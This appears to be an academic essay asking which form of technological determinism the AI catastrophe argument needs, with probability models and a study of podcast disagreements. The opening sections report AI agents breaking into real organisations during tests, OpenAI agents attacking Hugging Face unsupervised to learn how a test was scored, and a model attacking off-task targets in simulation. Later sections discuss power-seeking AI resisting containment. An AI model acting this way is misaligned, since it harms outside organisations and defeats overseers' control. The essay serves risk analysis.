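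*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models broke into three real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly.

These findings leave little doubt that the agents operated unsupervised. No person approved their steps, and OpenAI did not know about them for some time. According to OpenAI's own report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

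The evidence on unintended aims is good but harder to interpret. The agents at Hugging Face pursued at least an intermediate aim that OpenAI had not intended, but their final aim is less clear. They may have aimed for high scores for their own sake, perhaps as a side effect of training, or they may have been trying to do well on the test, as OpenAI intended, without enough regard for what they were allowed to do. Anthropic's cases may not involve an unintended aim at all. If a faulty test connects a model to a real company when its instructions describe a practice target, the model may break in while doing exactly what it was told.

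The Hugging Face attack fits instrumental convergence fairly well, since information about the scoring would be useful to almost any agent that wanted a high score. But about 500 of the agents did not join in. The UK AI Security Institute ran another set of tests entirely in simulation, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The Next Web (September 2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a large difference between two models from one company supports Thorstad's view that design and training matter a great deal, though it is not reassuring that the newer model attacked more often.

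OpenAI decided to run the test and, after the attack, to pause part of its training, so none of this is evidence that nobody was steering development.

The incidents also do not show that a catastrophe is likely. Wanting to know how a test is scored is very different from wanting lasting power over people, and OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they had done. To support the strongest of the claims Thorstad distinguishes, investigators would need to find agents that kept going when people tried to stop them, even when the agents understood that this would do enormous harm to humanity.

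## Which form of determinism the catastrophe argument needs

To check whether the catastrophe argument depends on determinism or only sounds determinist, we can test each of its four premises. For each one, we first assume that no form of determinism is true, then add the forms back one at a time until the premise becomes plausible. A premise counts as plausible if a reasonable person could give it at least an even chance, assuming the earlier premises hold. Even chances on all four premises give the 6 percent risk calculated earlier.

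The forms run from weakest to strongest, and each step keeps the ones before it.

1. No determinism: people foresee what a technology will do, and they effectively decide whether to build it and how to use it.
2. Unintended effects: people still decide, but they cannot foresee everything.
3. Norms: people also treat efficiency or inevitability as beyond question.
4. Competition: rivals also put pressure on people who would rather hold back.
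5. Hard determinism: the outcome is the same whatever people do.

Unintended effects, norms and competition are all sources of soft determinism here, listed from easiest to hardest to remove. Research can reduce the ignorance that leads to unintended effects, and a campaign can change a norm, but only an agreement between rivals can end a race. Competition represents nomological determinism because it is the best-supported lawlike mechanism. A law would amount to hard determinism if nobody could change its conditions.

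### Testing each premise

The building premise is that someone will build AI systems able to overpower human control. Few people would want such a system if they could foresee everything and choose freely. Ignorance makes the premise more likely, because a company that doesn't believe the warnings and expects only profits may build one. But governments have heard the warnings too, and could demand proof of safety first. A belief in inevitability matters mainly when developers are competing and would lose by coming second. Competition makes the premise plausible because it gives even a frightened government a reason to continue.

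Which form of determinism the catastrophe argument needs is a close call. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out an argument with six premises about the period to 2070. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how useful power is, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy them. An incentive is a reason to choose something, so people who respond to one are still choosing. Anyone who doubts that governments will ever believe the warnings could accept that ignorance and ordinary incentives are enough for these systems to be built, even without a race.

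The control premise, that such systems may pursue aims their makers did not intend, requires only that technology have unintended effects. It would be false if developers could foresee everything that training does. Vold and Harris give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its engineers had not foreseen some of its moves and struggled to interpret them. The example supports only part of the premise, since AlphaGo's aim was still to win at Go, as its engineers intended. It shows that people can build a system without being able to predict what it will do, which can be explained without a theory of history.

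The deployment premise is that people will give such systems enough reach to do catastrophic harm, or that the systems will gain it. People may give a system access because they do not know it has an aim that nobody intended. Similarly, Carlsmith's third premise, which he treats as uncertain, is that building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.

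AI could also gain catastrophic reach without anyone deciding to give it that reach, for example if thousands of employers each gave an agent access to a few accounts. Vold and Harris argue that even a narrow system, one that excels only at specific tasks, could be dangerous enough if its aims conflicted with people's interests and it controlled something critical, such as stock markets or military decisions. If organisations take decades to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the premise will take longer to come true, but slow adoption alone would not make it false.

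Which form of determinism the correction premise needs depends on how many chances society gets. If the first serious failure is final, unintended effects are enough, because people can't prevent a failure they didn't foresee or repair it afterwards. If failures start small, people will probably notice them, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. The premise then needs something that stops people from fixing a problem they know about, which competition could do by penalising whoever pauses.

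Carlsmith explains why a first failure might be final. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it, and might be more intelligent than they are. That is a reason to expect correction to fail even in a society that is free to respond, though it depends on a system far more capable than any so far.

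In the table, "yes" marks the first form that makes each premise plausible.

| Premise | No determinism | Unintended effects | Norms | Competition | Hard determinism | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | No | No | No | Yes | Not needed | Rivals give even worried governments a reason to continue. |
| Control | No | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Training can produce aims that developers did not foresee. |
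| Deployment | No | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | People give useful systems access when they do not know about a hidden aim. |
| Correction, if the first serious failure is final | No | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Nobody gets a second chance to repair the failure. |
| Correction, if failures start small | No | No | No | Yes | Not needed | Rivalry discourages people from fixing problems they have noticed. |

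Some of these entries are debatable, particularly the one for building. Norms are never listed first, but they can still make a premise more likely to hold. For example, a hospital that compares only costs will probably give an AI system more access than one that also considers what could go wrong. No premise needs hard determinism, because none of them implies that every possible response would fail.

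### How the strength of the conclusion changes the answer

An even chance for each premise supports a warning, not a prophecy. To see what a stronger conclusion would need, we can combine the risk under each social response with the probability of that response. In the earlier notation, where T means that the dangerous capability is within technical reach, C is catastrophe and s is a response:

P(C | T) = the sum, over every response s, of P(s | T) × P(C | T, s)

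Suppose that two forecasters agree about the risk under each response but disagree about how society will respond. The figures are invented.

| Response | Risk of catastrophe under it | Probability, first forecaster | Probability, second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective restraint | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| Partial restraint | 10% | 35% | 8% |
| No restraint | 50% | 15% | 2% |
| Total risk | | 11.5% | 2.7% |

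Both forecasters think that society's response can change the risk fiftyfold, so neither is close to hard determinism. The first thinks effective restraint is the most likely response, but still estimates a total risk of 11.5 percent. Most of that risk, 7.5 percentage points, comes from the 15 percent chance of no restraint.

A forecaster who claims a total of 90 percent or more must give effective restraint a low probability. Let q be that probability, and suppose that every other response is certain to fail. The total is then 0.01q + (1 − q), or 1 − 0.99q, which is at least 90 percent only if q is at most about 10 percent. If the other responses fail only 95 percent of the time, q can be at most about 5 percent. A forecaster who puts the total at 50 percent can set q at 50 percent, provided every other response is certain to fail.

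Being nearly certain of catastrophe requires either hard determinism, on which even effective restraint would not help, or great confidence that society will fail to restrain itself. That confidence is hard to justify, since people have held back other valuable technologies and AI companies have paused some of their work. But those pauses fell far short of restraint that would cut the risk to 1 percent, so the record does not show that effective restraint is likely either. Yudkowsky and Soares's title commits them to neither position, because it concerns only what would happen if somebody built superintelligence.

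Published estimates of a serious risk can rest on premises that are each only moderately probable. Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, from the kind of scenario he describes, at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later. If his six premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61 percent to give a total of 5 percent and about 68 percent to give 10 percent, so a small change of opinion about each premise would double the total. His estimates are subjective, and he calls them highly unstable.

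There may also be more than one route to catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up two. In both, people build transformative AI and AI takes over. On one route the AI is misaligned. On the other it is well aligned, but people cannot correct it. Writing p₁ for the chance of transformative AI, p₂ for a takeover, p₃ for misalignment and p₄ for an aligned AI that people cannot correct, with each probability conditional on the steps before it, the total is:

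p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is 50 percent, the first route contributes 12.5 percent and the second about 6 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises for only one route can therefore understate the risk.

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity could survive, and describe four ways. The science may be too hard, humanity may ban the research, powerful AI may have goals that leave people unharmed, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough. They argue that an optimist could rule out significant risk only by being unreasonably confident in these stories.

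Whether that confidence is unreasonable depends on what counts as a significant risk. To bring the risk down to 1 percent, each of the four would need about a 68 percent chance of working, assuming the others had failed. That is a high probability for a worldwide ban. But someone who is 99 percent sure that the science is too hard doesn't need the other three to reach that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor are in roughly this position when they call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, and an argument about determinism would not change their minds.

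### Determinists about building, constructivists about governance

Critics sometimes accuse people who warn about AI of inconsistency, because these people sound like determinists when they predict that someone will build superintelligence but like constructivists when they recommend laws and treaties. Constructivists think that people decide what a technology becomes and does. The critics ask why a society that is free enough to govern AI is not also free enough to refuse it.

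The two views are consistent if they are about different things. Someone can believe that cars were bound to arrive once people had good engines and roads, and also that legislators chose whether to require seat belts. Similarly, a person can think that AI capabilities will keep growing but that what companies allow their AI agents to do is not predetermined. Kapoor and Narayanan can use the same defence, since they expect dangerous capabilities to spread despite efforts to stop them but think people can limit the harm.

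MIRI holds almost the reverse combination of views. It thinks governments could prevent superintelligence, but that catastrophe would almost certainly follow if anyone built it with today's methods. MIRI can be confident about what such a machine would do without being confident that people will build it, because these are separate questions. Oldenburg and Papyshev find a clearer conflict in Andreessen, who rejects technological determinism in theory but assumes that technological progress and free markets reliably make people flourish.

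The views can also concern different time scales. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Dafoe pointed to long-run patterns that seem to resist anyone's efforts to change them. For example, the economies of Germany and Japan returned to roughly their pre-war paths within a decade of being devastated in the Second World War. Yet he also said that much can depend on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments, and gave this as a reason for his move to Google DeepMind, where he could advise its leaders. A person who accepts both claims will look for moments when action would have a lasting effect. Dafoe thinks that a naive picture of what is possible leads people to waste effort on changes the system will resist.

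This defence works only if the near future of AI is one of those pivotal moments. But someone who believes that has less reason to treat the building premise as settled, because the decisions of a few leaders could then affect whether anyone builds superintelligence as well as how it is governed.

Dafoe and the historian Alex Roland disagree about how much choice competition leaves. Jedlička reports in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Roland compares technology to an open door. People choose to open it when they invent something, and choose again whether to go through when they adopt the invention. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Roland's picture better fits the first group to adopt a technology, while Dafoe's better fits the groups that then have to follow or lose out.

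A person who thinks AI is unstoppable is being inconsistent if their reason for thinking so would also defeat the response they recommend. Suppose an adviser says that no treaty could stop superintelligence because countries will never give up an advantage to their rivals, but then recommends a treaty that makes every country spend five years testing each new system. That treaty would require countries to give up much the same advantage, so she needs to explain why they would accept it when they would refuse a treaty to stop superintelligence.

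She may have an answer if rivals would lose much less under her proposal than under a halt. Amodei calls stopping infeasible but wants companies and governments to agree on a slower pace. For illustration, suppose a country will break any agreement that makes it lose more than 10 points. If it would lose 50 points from a halt and 5 from a speed limit, it will reject the halt and keep to the speed limit, so there is no contradiction. In practice, though, a limit light enough for every rival to accept may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

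Vold and Harris discuss a case of Bostrom's in which developers can add the necessary safety controls only when a system is nearly finished. The leading team would then have to pause just when a competitor could most easily overtake it. It is inconsistent to cite competition to show that AI is coming, and then ignore it by relying on companies to be careful at the last moment. An agreement made years earlier would avoid this inconsistency, as long as it still bound the companies then.

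### What rejecting determinism changes

If hard determinism is false, anyone who makes the hard building claim or the hard outcome claim must give up that claim. But both forecasters in the example already reject hard determinism, and their totals still differ by a factor of more than four. To choose between them, we need evidence about how likely society is to restrain AI and how well restraint would work.

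Yudkowsky and Soares are determinists under boyd's broad definition of determinism as "if x, then y", because they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with something like today's techniques, everyone will die. Their claim is conditional, so pointing out that nobody has to build superintelligence does not refute it. A critic has to show that people could build it with such techniques and survive, which depends on the AI systems and on how well people could contain them.

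Rejecting determinism does correct one mistake, that of treating a scenario without any social response as a forecast. Jedlička criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. Ishizaki and Sugiyama state that the model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Such a model can show what would happen if nobody intervened. In the example above, the risk without restraint is 50 percent, while the first forecaster's total is 11.5 percent. A reader who mistook the 50 percent for the total risk would overstate it more than fourfold.

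Some recent writers avoid this mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not assume that anyone will develop artificial general intelligence, or that future systems must seek power or escape control, and it treats arguments that do as conditional. According to the paper, research has established particular ways for AI systems to fail, but not a probability of extinction. The paper also calls for an explanation of how a disruption would become permanent, since severe damage and failed oversight do not automatically lead to an existential catastrophe.

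Vold and Harris are similarly cautious about the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. They think it is neither inevitable nor impossible. Each improvement might bring smaller gains than the last, designers might build systems with no motive to improve themselves, or the necessary resources might run out. Their argument requires only that these obstacles might be absent, so proving that nothing about AI is inevitable would not refute it. But a conclusion about mere possibility gives little guidance on how much to spend on prevention.

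### Where the two sides part ways

If the dispute were mainly about determinism, we would expect optimists and pessimists to disagree most about whether people can choose not to build dangerous AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The study used several large language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises of five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions.

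On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models classified 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions. They then used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the arguments |
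|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining 4 percent or so of the roots. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and much less about facts than the number of facts in their arguments suggests.

One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun likens AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades of gradual improvement. Yampolskiy likens permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between them, but only three roots:

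- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AI systems could counter rogue ones and so make failures recoverable
- whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

All three are relevant to the correction premise, and none is about whether people are free to refuse the technology. Two of them depend on whether a failure would be final, and so does how much determinism the correction premise needs.

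Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the causal mechanism they rely on. The most common pessimistic mechanism, cited by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for humans. The most common optimistic one, cited by 10, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. The choice not to build appears far less often. One optimist argues that companies and individuals can choose not to create superintelligence because narrow AI can solve the valuable problems. One pessimist argues that survival requires a halt but that the public outcry needed to bring one about is unlikely.

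The debate has been summed up as one between "design" and "emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, while pessimists tend to see it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee. This is close to a dispute about unintended effects, the weakest form of determinism in the test.

The study is a limited check on determinism. Its categories do not include determinism, so a determinist claim could be classified as a forecast or a causal claim. Ten speakers argue that technology grows faster than human wisdom and oversight, which could be a soft or hard determinist claim depending on whether they think people could catch up. The guests of one podcast are also not a fair sample of everyone in the debate, and historians of technology might well have raised human choice more often. Two doctoral students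 accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how well the models identified the roots of disagreements.

Koçak and colleagues hope that evidence can narrow disagreements about forecasts and causes. It can probably narrow those about the speed of progress, which researchers already measure. It is harder to test whether people could recover from a failure, because repairing small failures does not show that they could repair a large one, and nobody could safely run the experiment that would settle it.
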